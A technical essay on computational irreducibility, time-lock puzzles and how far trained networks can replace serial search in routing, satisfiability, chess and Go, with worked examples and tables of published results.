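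A process can meet one of these conditions without the others. Helpers who add up a list of numbers in pairs need fewer rounds than one person adding them in sequence, but they do just as many additions. Simulating n steps of a cellular automaton from a single 1 takes about n<sup>2</sup> cell updates in n rounds. A method that needed only n updates, one after another, would avoid nearly all of that work but still take n rounds.

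For automata that can simulate any computer program, questions about the unlimited future can be undecidable, which means that no program answers all of them correctly. A longer chain of thought doesn't help. But the state after a million steps can always be computed by running them.

### A formal definition

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, looked for a definition that would make Wolfram's claim precise. The definition can't just require every method to pass through all the earlier states, because a program could work through a slightly altered copy of each state and convert only the last one, which would avoid the true states without being a shortcut. The definition must also be limited to programs that work for every number of steps n, because for any one n the fastest program just prints a stored answer.

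The definition therefore allows altered copies of the states. An automaton is irreducible if every program that computes its nth state for all n has to write down, for steps 1, 2, 3 and so on in order, data that a fixed converter can quickly turn into the true state at that step. "Quickly" means in far less time than the fastest simulation needs for an average step.

Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no program can then beat the fastest simulation by more than a constant factor. If a program seems faster, adding the converter makes it write out every true state, which turns it into a simulation. The conversions take negligible time in total, so the original program was already about as slow as a simulation.

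Taken literally, the definition may still be too strict, because it also covers wasteful programs, and such a program can compute a cell by repeatedly recomputing the three cells above it, without ever writing down a whole row. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) develops the definition further and cites work by Reisinger and colleagues suggesting that irreducibility depends on how a problem is represented. Zwirn and Delahaye also measure the running time of one machine, so their definition concerns total work rather than parallel rounds. They leave open the problem of proving that any particular process meets the definition.

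### Rule 90 has a formula

In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. In Rule 110, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right was 1, and a 1 becomes 0 only if both its neighbours were 1. From a single 1, they begin like this:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 000010000 |
| 1 | 000101000 | 000110000 |
| 2 | 001000100 | 001110000 |
| 3 | 010101010 | 011010000 |
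| 4 | 100000001 | 111110000 |

Under Rule 90, each 1 in effect sends one copy of itself left and one right at every step, and two copies that land on the same cell cancel out. To land i places to the right of the start after t steps, a copy must move right k = (t + i)/2 times and left the rest of the time. The number of such routes is the binomial coefficient C(t, k), the number of ways to choose which k of the t steps go right. The cell therefore holds a 1 if C(t, k) is odd. If t + i is odd, no route exists and the cell holds a 0.

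Nobody has to calculate the coefficient itself. By a theorem of Lucas, which Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, uses to study other rules, C(t, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k has a 1 above it in the binary form of t. For the cell 36 places to the right at step 100, k is 68:

| Number | Binary form |
|---|---|
| t = 100 | 1100100 |
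| k = 68 | 1000100 |

Both 1s in 68 have a 1 above them, so the cell holds a 1. For the cell two places further right, k is 69, or 1000101 in binary. Its last 1 has a 0 above it, so that cell holds a 0. A simulation would have taken about 10,000 cell updates. Simulating one million steps would take about 10<sup>12</sup> updates, while the formula compares only 20 pairs of digits.

A circuit can compare all the digits at once, so its depth is constant. The shortcut also works for any other starting row, because the patterns from the separate 1s overlap and cancel. Each later cell is the parity of the starting cells at certain distances, and parity is in TC0. The number of steps therefore doesn't prevent a network from answering in a single pass, although it may fail to learn the method, as many networks do with parity.

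### Rule 110 can run any program

Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can imitate any computer program, given the right starting row. But his construction slowed the imitated program down exponentially, so it couldn't show how hard it is to predict Rule 110 for a moderate number of steps. In *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (2006), Neary and Woods found a construction with only a polynomial slowdown and concluded that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete.

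Any problem in P has a program that solves it in polynomial time. That program and its input can be translated into a starting row for Rule 110, and the answer can be read from the cells after polynomially many steps. A fast parallel method for predicting Rule 110 would therefore give the answer without simulating every step.

The claim that no such method exists depends on the conjecture that NC is smaller than P. Liu and colleagues call NC "TC" in their Serial Scaling Hypothesis. The weaker conjecture that TC0 is smaller than P is enough to put Rule 110 beyond a single forward pass.

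Neary and Woods's result concerns the worst case, in which the starting row encodes a difficult computation. A random row, or one with a single 1, could be much easier to predict. The result also allows modest speed-ups. A cell's value ten steps from now depends on 21 cells, so it can be looked up in a table with 2<sup>21</sup> (about 2.1 million) entries. With this table, a thousand steps take a hundred rounds of lookups. If the conjecture is true, no polynomial-size circuit can reduce the number of rounds to a fixed power of log n for every starting row.

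A related limit on total work does not depend on any conjecture. Zwirn and Delahaye show that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program, by more than a factor of about (log n)<sup>2</sup>. If someone could, every program would run faster than a classical theorem allows. The limit applies to programs as a whole, so an individual program may still have a shortcut.

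### Rule 30 is unproved

Less is known about Rule 30, although it is the most famous example of apparent irreducibility. A cell's new value is

left XOR (centre OR right),

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. From a single 1, the centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and shows no obvious pattern after that. In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions: whether the column ever starts repeating, whether 0s and 1s are equally common in the long run, and whether computing the nth cell takes an effort at least proportional to n.

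The last of these questions is about one aspect of irreducibility. Wolfram suspects the answer is yes but has no proof. He ran many statistical tests on the column and found no significant departure from randomness. He also tried to find a neural network that could compute it with less work, but failed. These failures are only weak evidence that no shortcut exists. The claim in Wolfram Science that parallel computation can't help much with Rule 30 is also only a suspicion. Nobody has shown that Rule 30 can imitate arbitrary programs, so the argument for Rule 110 doesn't apply to it.

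Recent progress has been limited. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proves that the centre column can't end in an unbroken run of 0s or 1s. It could still, as far as anyone has proved, end in 0, 1, 0, 1 repeated forever. Nersissian gives formulas like the one for Rule 90 for diagonals near the edge of the pattern. On the eighth diagonal from the right, the cell in row n is 1 if

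C(n + 10, 14) + C(n + 1, 9) + C(n, 16)

is odd. But the centre column crosses a new diagonal in every row, so each of its cells needs a different formula. As Nersissian notes, the existence of a short formula doesn't limit the work of finding it.

### Locking a message behind a series of squarings

Cryptographers want problems that are slow to solve even with many computers. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a chosen amount of time had passed. They used repeated squaring rather than a short encryption key that the reader has to guess, because a thousand computers can search for such a key a thousand times as fast as one.

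The sender multiplies two secret primes, p and q, to get n, and publishes n, a starting number a and a number of squarings t. To unlock the message, the reader squares a, keeps the remainder after division by n, squares that, and so on, t times. For a toy puzzle, let p = 11 and q = 23, so n = 253, and let a = 2. The first ten squarings give

4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71.

The eleventh squaring requires the result of the tenth, 71, and someone who knows only n has no obvious way to get it without the earlier results. The sender, who also knows the factors p and q, has a faster method. Squaring ten times is the same as raising 2 to the power 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. By a theorem of Euler, if a number shares no factor with n, the remainders of its powers after division by n repeat every (p − 1)(q − 1) = 10 × 22 = 220 multiplications. The sender can therefore replace the exponent 1,024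 with 1,024 − 4 × 220 = 144, and 2<sup>144</sup> also leaves a remainder of 71 after division by 253.

With ten squarings this hardly saves any work. With a million, the sender first finds that 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> leaves a remainder of 56 after division by 220, then that 2<sup>56</sup> leaves 163 after division by 253. This takes about 30 multiplications instead of a million. (In a toy puzzle, the reader has another way out, because the results return to 4 after 21 squarings. With large, well-chosen primes, the cycle is far too long for this.)

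The shortcut requires knowing 220, and computing 220 from 253 is as hard as factoring 253. For a modulus with hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to do this on ordinary computers. If the modulus is a prime p, anyone can use p − 1 instead, so the shortcut was available for the squaring task on which Li and colleagues trained their networks. If every question used the same composite modulus, a network could also store the factors in its weights. It would still need many multiplications in a row, because the reduced exponent has about as many digits as the modulus.

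Rivest and colleagues wrote only that repeated squaring "seems" to be sequential, and the security of time-lock puzzles built on it still rests on that assumption. Rotem and Segev (2020) proved that a generic method for speeding it up would also factor the modulus, even with preprocessing and polynomially many processors. Generic methods use only ordinary arithmetic on remainders and don't exploit how a computer represents them, so other methods might still work. *Optimization Modulo Integer Linear-Exponential Programs* (2025) lists the difficulty of repeated squaring as a conjecture, and *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) still uses it as the representative example of a time-lock puzzle.

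### Coarse answers

Few people who ask about a physical process want to know the state of every part. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about 10<sup>25</sup> air molecules, each of which becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The office's temperature is much easier to predict.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such coarse descriptions in all 256 rules. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and gave each block a label, using fewer labels than there are possible blocks. A labelling works if the labels of a block and its two neighbours always determine the block's label N steps later. The labels then follow their own automaton, whose predictions are exact but leave out the details.

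Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and labelled a block 1 only if all three cells were 1. After three steps of Rule 146, a block is labelled 1 only if it and both its neighbours were labelled 1 before. The blocks therefore follow Rule 128, under which every finite run of 1s shrinks from both ends until it disappears. A run of ten blocks labelled 1, which spans 30 cells, disappears after five steps of Rule 128, or 15 steps of Rule 146.

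They found a working labelling for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and other symmetric versions. Larger blocks might have worked for these rules, but computing power limited the search.

The figure of 240 overstates how many rules become easy to predict, because the coarse version can be as complex as the original. For Rule 110, blocks of 11 cells have 2,048 possible patterns, and the labelling removed only 463 of them. Israeli and Goldenfeld found one trivial coarse version, which tracks only whether the block 01010 appears, and that block never appears after the starting row. They describe Rule 110 as proven irreducible because it can run any program. Zwirn and Delahaye, who consider only a starting row with a single 1, leave the question open.

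Failing this test doesn't rule out every coarse answer. In the first billion steps of Rule 30, Wolfram counted 500,025,038 ones in the centre column, or 50.0025%. "About half" accurately describes the share of ones in those cells, though nobody has proved that the share tends to one half. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves only that, with a random starting row, a cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at every later step.

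Weather forecasters already use networks that learn to make coarse predictions. A conventional model divides the atmosphere into boxes and applies the laws of physics to them in steps of several minutes. Since February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has also run a learned model, AIFS, which predicts six hours ahead in each pass. Each pass starts from the previous result, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 passes, while a conventional model with ten-minute steps would need 1,440 steps. The centre reports that AIFS is more accurate than its physics-based model on many measures, by up to 20%.

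Training on decades of past weather amortises some of the computation, because the physics stays the same and only the day's weather is new. The network can therefore take longer steps, but it still has to take 40 of them in order.

### When the details matter

An approximate answer works only if the details it leaves out don't affect the result, which they always do in a time-lock puzzle. The toy puzzle gives 163 after 20 squarings and 4 after 21, and only the exact number unlocks the message. Approximation also fails when Rule 110 runs a program whose answer is a single cell.

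Chaotic systems pose a different obstacle, because small errors grow until they affect the large-scale outcome. A simple example is the logistic map, which replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) at every step. A small error roughly doubles at each step on average, so a starting value correct to ten decimal places gives useful predictions for about 33 steps, and ten more decimal places add only another 33.

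Zwirn and Delahaye list this map as a candidate for irreducibility when the numbers have a limited number of digits. With exact numbers, however, it has a shortcut. If the starting value is sin<sup>2</sup> θ, the value after n steps is

x<sub>n</sub> = sin<sup>2</sup>(2<sup>n</sup> θ).

The formula gives any step without computing the earlier ones, but each doubling of θ also doubles any error in it. Predicting step 1,000 requires knowing θ to about 300 decimal places. The difficulty is therefore a lack of information about the starting value, not a lack of serial computation, and simulating every step from a rounded starting value would also fail.

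Weather forecasts are uncertain because nobody can measure the whole atmosphere exactly. A network trained to minimise its average error tends to blur its forecast when several outcomes are possible. So forecasters also run models many times from slightly different starting conditions and report how often each outcome occurs. These runs don't depend on one another, so extra computers can do them all at once.

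## Answering NP-hard search problems with one pass of a trained network

For some problems, training can replace most of a search. One is the travelling salesman problem, the NP-hard search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Even 20 cities allow about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> different tours. *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018) describes a trained network that produces one tour of 20 cities without comparing it with any other. Its tours were on average 0.34% longer than the shortest ones.

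### Training as stored computation

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes amortisation as learning to predict the solutions of similar problems from the structure that they share. This can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem from scratch. In the notation of *Meta Optimal Transport* (2022), training looks for weights θ that minimise

E<sub>φ∼P</sub> [J(ẑ<sub>θ</sub>(φ); φ)].

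Here φ is one problem, such as a map, and P is the distribution of problems. The network's answer is ẑ<sub>θ</sub>(φ), J is the quantity that answer should minimize, such as the length of the tour, and E is the average over P.

Training is a long serial computation. For maps of 100 cities, Kool and colleagues updated the weights 250,000 times, each time starting from the weights the previous update produced. Each update used 512 new maps in parallel, but the network chose the cities of each tour one after another. Training therefore required about 25 million choices in sequence, while the trained network needs only 100 for a new map. The weights store general information about short tours from those updates.

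Training can take more time than the network later saves. Kool and colleagues trained their network for about 46 hours on two graphics processors, and it then built 10,000 tours in 6 seconds. Concorde, a program that finds the shortest tour exactly, took about 3 minutes for the same maps. If we ignore the difference in hardware, training saves time only after about 9.5 million maps. The network's tours are also 4.5% too long. Kool and colleagues wanted a method that could also learn variants of the problem for which nobody has designed a good program, and they did not aim to beat Concorde.

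### What NP-hardness leaves open

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a fast program could still find the shortest tour on nearly all the maps people care about. Kool and colleagues give the example of a scientist planning a walk past the posters at a conference. Posters usually hang in a regular layout, so the scientist only needs a method that works on maps of that type. Training also fits the network to particular types of map, because it minimises an average over P. A map that P almost never produces has hardly any effect on the weights, however bad the network's tour is.

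A program could also find a tour that is nearly the shortest. Sanjeev Arora showed in the 1990s that for cities on a flat map, a polynomial-time program can find a tour within any fixed percentage of the shortest length. Unless P = NP, this isn't possible for every NP-hard problem. For example, the maximum independent set problem asks for the largest group of nodes in a graph with no links between them, and no polynomial-time program could guarantee a group of even a fixed fraction of that size on every graph.

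A table could in principle hold the answers to all problems of one fixed size, but for the satisfiability of formulas with 40 variables and 170 clauses of three variables each, it would need more than 10<sup>500</sup> entries. A network's weights can hold only regularities that many problems share, and their number does not grow with the size of the problem. Larger networks and unlimited training would probably still not be enough for every formula. In 1980 Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that if polynomial-size circuits could decide satisfiability, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of classes that begins with P and NP, would collapse to its second level. Most theorists think this very unlikely. The theorem applies however long it takes to find the circuits, so it covers training of any length.

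### Measuring how good a tour is

The optimality gap is the percentage by which a tour is longer than the best known one:

gap = (length of the tour − length of the best known tour) / length of the best known tour.

On random maps of 100 cities, the tours built by Kool and colleagues' network had an average length of 8.12, and the shortest tours had an average length of 7.76. The gap is 0.36/7.76, or about 4.6%. (Their own figure, from unrounded lengths, is 4.53%.)

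Even with a small gap, a trained network is useful only if it beats simple rules that need no training. On the same maps, always going to the nearest unvisited city gives a gap of 25%. Farthest insertion, which repeatedly takes the city farthest from the tour so far and adds it where it lengthens the tour least, gives 7.6%.

### Building a route one city at a time

The network's encoder runs the coordinates of all the cities through three attention layers, which produce a vector for each city. Its decoder uses these vectors to choose the next city, given the first city of the tour, the latest one and an average over all the cities. It excludes cities that are already on the tour. The encoder runs once, but the decoder runs again for every city and uses its previous choice, much as a language model does when it writes a chain of thought.

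The training signal is the length of the tour, so training doesn't require solved examples. The network builds a tour by picking cities at random according to its own probabilities. This tour is compared with the one that the best earlier version of the network builds by always picking the most probable city. If the new tour is shorter, training makes the choices that produced it more likely.

A greedy answer takes the most probable city every time. The network can also sample many tours and keep the shortest:

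| Cities | Gap of one greedy tour | Gap of the best of 1,280 tours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34% | 0.08% |
| 50 | 1.76% | 0.52% |
| 100 | 4.53% | 2.26% |

Sampling, a simple kind of runtime search, removed at least half of the remaining gap here. The tours are independent, so a graphics processor can build them in parallel.

Adding encoder layers soon brought little improvement. On 20 cities, the greedy gap was about 10.5% with no encoder layers, 0.97% with one, 0.34% with three and 0.28% with eight. A decoder layer adds far more serial computation than an encoder layer, because the decoder runs once per city. A 42-layer decoder, for example, would run about 4,200 layers in sequence for a tour of 100 cities. That would be much more serial computation than one forward pass, although the network wouldn't compare tours.

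### Scoring every link at once

Other networks score all possible links between cities in parallel. Sun and Yang (2023), in *DIFUSCO*, trained a 12-layer diffusion model to do this. They started with optimal or nearly optimal tours that existing solvers had found by search, and labelled each link 1 if it belonged to the tour and 0 if it did not. They flipped some labels at random and trained the network to restore the originals.

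For a new map, the network starts from random labels and refines them in 50 passes. It outputs a heatmap of the probability that each link belongs to a good tour. A greedy decoder ranks the links by probability divided by length and adds them one by one, skipping any link that would give a city a third connection or close a loop before it includes every city.

Sun and Yang then added various kinds of search. One of them, 2-opt, repeatedly replaces two links in the finished tour with a shorter pair. The last row shows farthest insertion, which uses no network:

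| Method | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One heatmap, greedy decoding | 10.85% | 13.06% | 36.75% |
| Best of several heatmaps | 4.08% | 8.95% | 33.09% |
| One heatmap, greedy decoding, then 2-opt | 1.49% | 1.90% | 3.10% |
| One heatmap, then tree search | 0.46% | 1.17% | 2.58% |
| Farthest insertion | 10.57% | 11.25% | 12.29% |

Without repairs, the network's tours were no better than those of a simple rule, and at 10,000 cities they were far worse. On 500 cities, 2-opt removed 86% of the gap and added only about 1% to the running time. The network still contributed a lot, since on 100 cities 2-opt left a gap of 0.24% when it started from the network's tour and 3.54% without a network.

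A heatmap makes a poor tour on its own because the network learns to score each link separately, without the rule that the links must form a single loop (*HeatACO*, 2026). If a map has two equally good tours, a heatmap can give the links of both a probability of one half, and a greedy decoder may then combine parts of each. The decoder can't remove a link once it has accepted it. For one set of heatmaps in *TSP with Predictions* (2026), the average gap ranged from 8.5% to 122%, depending on the decoder. Christofides' algorithm, a 1970s method that uses no heatmap, had a gap of 8.7%.

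Extra denoising passes also helped. Sun and Yang found that 20 passes with four samples did about as well as one pass with 1,024 samples, in a small fraction of the time. Liu and colleagues' theorem implies that extra passes would not let a perfectly trained network solve inherently serial problems, but they can still help a real network correct its mistakes and settle on one of several good tours.

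### The state of the art in 2026

*Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues, 2026) describes ResizeCO, a system that gets useful scores from a single pass. It first learns from optimal tours on small maps, then trains on larger maps without solutions, using the length of the tour after 2-opt as the training signal. To answer, it runs the network once, builds a tour city by city from the scores, and improves the tour with k-opt, a search that exchanges up to k links at a time.

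The table compares it with the fastest setting of LKH-3, a leading conventional solver. The times are for the whole set of test maps:

| Cities | ResizeCO | LKH-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.329% in 2.6 seconds | 0.118% in 8.6 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.208% in 5.9 seconds | 0.139% in 23 seconds |
| 10,000 | 2.05% in 34 seconds | 0.085% in 5.6 minutes |

The network is faster, but the conventional solver still finds shorter tours. On 500 cities, training on larger maps helped ResizeCO more than the k-opt search did. Leaving out that training raised its gap to 2.71%, while leaving out the search raised it only to 0.456%.

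ResizeCO did even better at planning delivery routes for trucks with limited capacity. With 10,000 customers, it took 50 minutes to find routes 0.1% shorter than the reference solutions that HGS, another leading solver, had found in 512 hours.

### Larger and unfamiliar maps

Results like these depend on how closely the test maps resemble the training maps. GenSCO, another recent diffusion solver, had a gap of 0.245% on maps of 1,000 cities after training on maps of 500, but 25% on maps of 10,000 after training on maps of 1,000. Davidovitch and colleagues reduced this problem by continuing to train at the target size, which requires more training whenever the maps get much larger.

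The gap also depends on how the cities are laid out. Most of these networks train on cities placed uniformly at random. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) tested several of them on clustered cities. The greedy gap was 41% for the network by Kool and colleagues and 7.0% for a later one called POMO. When POMO was trained on clustered maps instead, its gap fell to 2.6%. Its architecture could evidently handle clusters, but its original weights encoded patterns that did not fit them.

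Real delivery problems combine both difficulties. On those with 7,000 to 15,000 customers, ResizeCO's routes were 8.6% longer than the reference solutions, although its routes had been shorter than the reference on random problems of similar size.

### Simple rules that beat networks

Some critics argue that neural networks do badly even on problems that suit them. In *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022) compared a greedy algorithm with a graph neural network that Schuetz and colleagues had built to find large independent sets. Each node in the network has a vector, which each layer updates using the vectors of the linked nodes. The greedy algorithm adds the node with the fewest links to the set, removes that node and its neighbours from the graph, and repeats. On random graphs with five links per node, the greedy algorithm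 found sets that were 6% larger. With a million nodes, it was more than 10,000 times as fast.

In *Reply to*, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) answered that greedy rules are bound to do well on such sparse graphs and that real problems have more structure. A better network and a different penalty for linked nodes closed the gap on graphs with three links per node, but a small gap remained on graphs with five. They also pointed out that their network updates all nodes in parallel, whereas the greedy rule works through them in sequence. This is a difference in serial depth, but it doesn't help a user if the network takes longer and gives a worse answer.

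This dispute says little about amortisation, because the network trains from scratch on every graph and carries nothing over to the next one. Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, provide a better test. They trained several networks on 4,000 graphs each and tested them on new graphs of the same kind. For random graphs with 1,000 nodes and an average of 100 links per node, the average sizes of the independent sets were:

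| Method | Nodes in the set |
|---|---|
| KaMIS, a conventional solver with local search | 66.6 |
| LwD, a network that adds several nodes at a time | 63.9 |
| LTFT, a network that adds one node at a time | 60.9 |
| Greedy rule | 60.6 |
| DIFUSCO, which scores all nodes at once | 55.4 |

The greedy rule and the three networks each had 20 attempts. KaMIS ran on a single processor core, and its lead grew as graphs became larger or denser. Wu and colleagues also compared the order in which the methods would pick nodes and found that LTFT had learned to behave much like the greedy rule. Unlike LwD and LTFT, KaMIS can remove a node it chose earlier to make room for others.

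### Finding values that satisfy a formula

A nearly correct answer is much less useful in satisfiability, where a solution has to make every clause in a formula true. A clause is a condition such as "x<sub>1</sub> or not x<sub>3</sub> or x<sub>7</sub>". *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) introduced a network for this problem called NeuroSAT. Its input is a graph with a node for each clause, each variable and each variable's negation. In each round, the network updates every clause's vector from the vectors of the variables and negations in that clause, then updates the variable and negation vectors from the clause vectors. After 26 rounds, it computes a score for each variable and negation, and uses the average to classify the formula as satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

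The training signal for each formula is a single bit, which is 1 if the formula has a solution. The training formulas come in pairs that differ in one place, and only one formula in each pair is satisfiable, so the network can't rely on crude statistics such as the number of clauses.

NeuroSAT correctly classified 85% of formulas with 40 variables. When it classified a formula as satisfiable, its vectors usually formed two clusters, one for true and one for false. Selsam and colleagues could extract a solution from these clusters for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, although the training data contained no solutions.

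NeuroSAT learned to search serially, with each round building on the one before. On satisfiable formulas with 200 variables, it solved fewer than 10% in 26 rounds and 25% in four times as many rounds. The weights were the same in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from the additional rounds. Selsam and colleagues acknowledge that NeuroSAT is far less reliable than conventional solvers, which handle some practical formulas with millions of variables.

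### Random formulas near the threshold

Random formulas get harder to solve as the number of clauses per variable approaches a threshold. Large random formulas below the threshold almost always have a solution, and those above it almost never do. Solutions are rare just below it. The threshold is about 4.27 for clauses with three variables (3-SAT) and about 9.93 for clauses with four (4-SAT). In 4-SAT, the solutions split into many separate clusters before the ratio reaches the threshold.

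Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, tested NeuroSAT and its successor QuerySAT on such formulas. They compared them with Focused Metropolis Search, which repeatedly picks a clause that is still false and considers changing one of its variables. The first two columns of results cover formulas with up to 256 variables. The last two give the estimated number of clauses per variable up to which a method still solves typical formulas when they are very large:

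| Method | 3-SAT solved | 4-SAT solved | 3-SAT limit | 4-SAT limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 47.5% | 3.8 | 8.1 or less |
| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 66.6% | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Focused Metropolis Search | 99.98% | 95.2% | 4.2 | 9.8 |

Many earlier studies tested networks only on 3-SAT, where they come close to conventional methods. The harder 4-SAT formulas separate them much more clearly.

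The networks needed more rounds for larger formulas, so Skenderi and colleagues ran them for twice as many rounds as there were variables, or 2,048 rounds for 1,024 variables. The conventional search could try up to about 105 million changes in sequence, but each one took so little computation that the search finished 3-SAT formulas of this size in 1.8 seconds on average, compared with 14.6 seconds for NeuroSAT.

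Theorists have also proved a limit for graph networks on typical random inputs. The proof relies on a property described in *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021). In some random problems, any two nearly optimal solutions are either very similar or very different. Suppose a method's solution changes only slightly when one link in the graph changes. Replacing the links one at a time until the whole graph is new then moves the solution gradually from the original to an unrelated one. On the way, it becomes moderately similar to the original, which no nearly optimal solution can be, so the method must at some point give a solution that isn't nearly optimal.

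*Barriers for the performance of graph neural networks* (2023) applies this argument to graph networks whose number of layers doesn't grow with the graph. After L layers, a node's vector depends only on nodes at most L links away, so changing one link affects few nodes. This limit holds for networks of any width and doesn't depend on a conjecture such as P ≠ NP. But because it relies on information traveling only one link per layer, it doesn't automatically apply to a transformer, in which attention connects all positions at once, or to a graph network that runs more rounds on larger graphs.

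### When a network can skip the search

The same method can do very well on one family of problems and badly on another. When DIFUSCO produced a single answer greedily, its independent sets were 0.34% smaller than the best known ones on graphs made from a standard collection of satisfiability problems, and 12.4% smaller on dense random graphs. Sun and Yang suspect that their architecture is a poor fit for random graphs, but other networks also did much worse on the random graphs than on the satisfiability graphs.

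A network benefits from being able to make most decisions using nearby information. A short tour mostly links cities that are close together, and the area around a city looks much the same on a map of 100 cities as on one of 1,000. Davidovitch and colleagues built information about near neighbours into every layer of ResizeCO's encoder. The encoder's attention stayed on nearby cities when the maps became ten times larger, while a plain transformer's did not.

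Mistakes must also do little harm and be easy to fix. A badly chosen link makes a tour slightly longer, and 2-opt can often replace it, whereas a single variable set to the wrong value can make a formula false, and correcting it may make other clauses false. If good solutions differ from one another by small changes, a rough first answer is likely to be close to one of them, but an overlap gap removes this advantage.

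A network can skip the search if the same hard part recurs across instances of the problem. Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT's architecture on formulas in which every unsatisfiable example contained one of three small contradictions. The trained network classified every test formula correctly because it had learned to recognise those three contradictions. The researchers don't expect it to recognise others.

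## Chess and Go: how much search training replaces

A chess or Go program can choose moves directly with its trained network or use the same network to guide a search. Comparing its play with and without search shows how much strength search adds beyond training.

Players and programmers measure strength in Elo points. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

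1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. A rating depends on the pool of opponents, so ratings from different pools are hard to compare.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

A game tree starts at the current position and branches with every legal move and every reply. The full tree is far too large to search, so programs use networks to choose which branches to search. A policy network assigns higher probabilities to more promising moves, and a value network estimates who will win. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which combines both in one network and learned Go only by playing itself.

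*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes AlphaGo Zero's search as a series of simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest sum of average value so far and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves to which the network gives a higher probability, and it shrinks each time the search visits them. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the search tree, the network evaluates it once, and the result updates the average value of every move on the path. After the simulations, the program is most likely to play the move it visited most often. The search is partly serial because each simulation uses the results of earlier ones.

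After 40 days of training, a tournament gave these ratings:

| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with 5 seconds of search per move | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 points, but the network alone was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which ran its search on 176 graphics processors.

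The network could learn so much from training because its targets came from search. It trained on positions from 29 million games of self-play, learning to predict the winner and how often the search had visited each move. A single pass through the network then approximates what an earlier version needed a search to find. But a better network also improves the search, so the targets keep improving as the network learns.

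AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn ladders, which human beginners learn early. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones across the board, and each move forces the reply. Whether the chase succeeds can depend on a single stone at the far end.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a chess engine's search a transformer could learn to replace. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and ran Stockfish 16, a leading engine, for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing.

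The largest transformer in "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" has 270 million parameters and 16 layers. Given a position and a move, it predicts Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after that move. To play, it scores every legal move, of which there are about 30 on average, and picks the best. Each move's score takes one forward pass that doesn't depend on the others, so scoring all the moves adds parallel computation but almost no serial depth.

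Ruoss and colleagues compared it with Stockfish, with AlphaZero, which applies AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, and with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same type:

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no search | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, as used to label the data | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, policy network alone | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
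| Leela, policy network alone | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |

The transformer solved nearly as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search. It is rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that labelled its data, which gives it an expected score of about 9% against that version.

The transformer reached a grandmaster's rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost games sooner, the two player pools have different rating scales, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) advise against the label "grandmaster" because nobody has tested such networks in slow games.

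Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the transformer's training data, so it did not simply memorise them. But it benefited from familiar positions. A smaller version's rating fell from 2,054 in standard chess to 1,539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting places. The network was equally deep in both games, so the drop must come from what it had learned.

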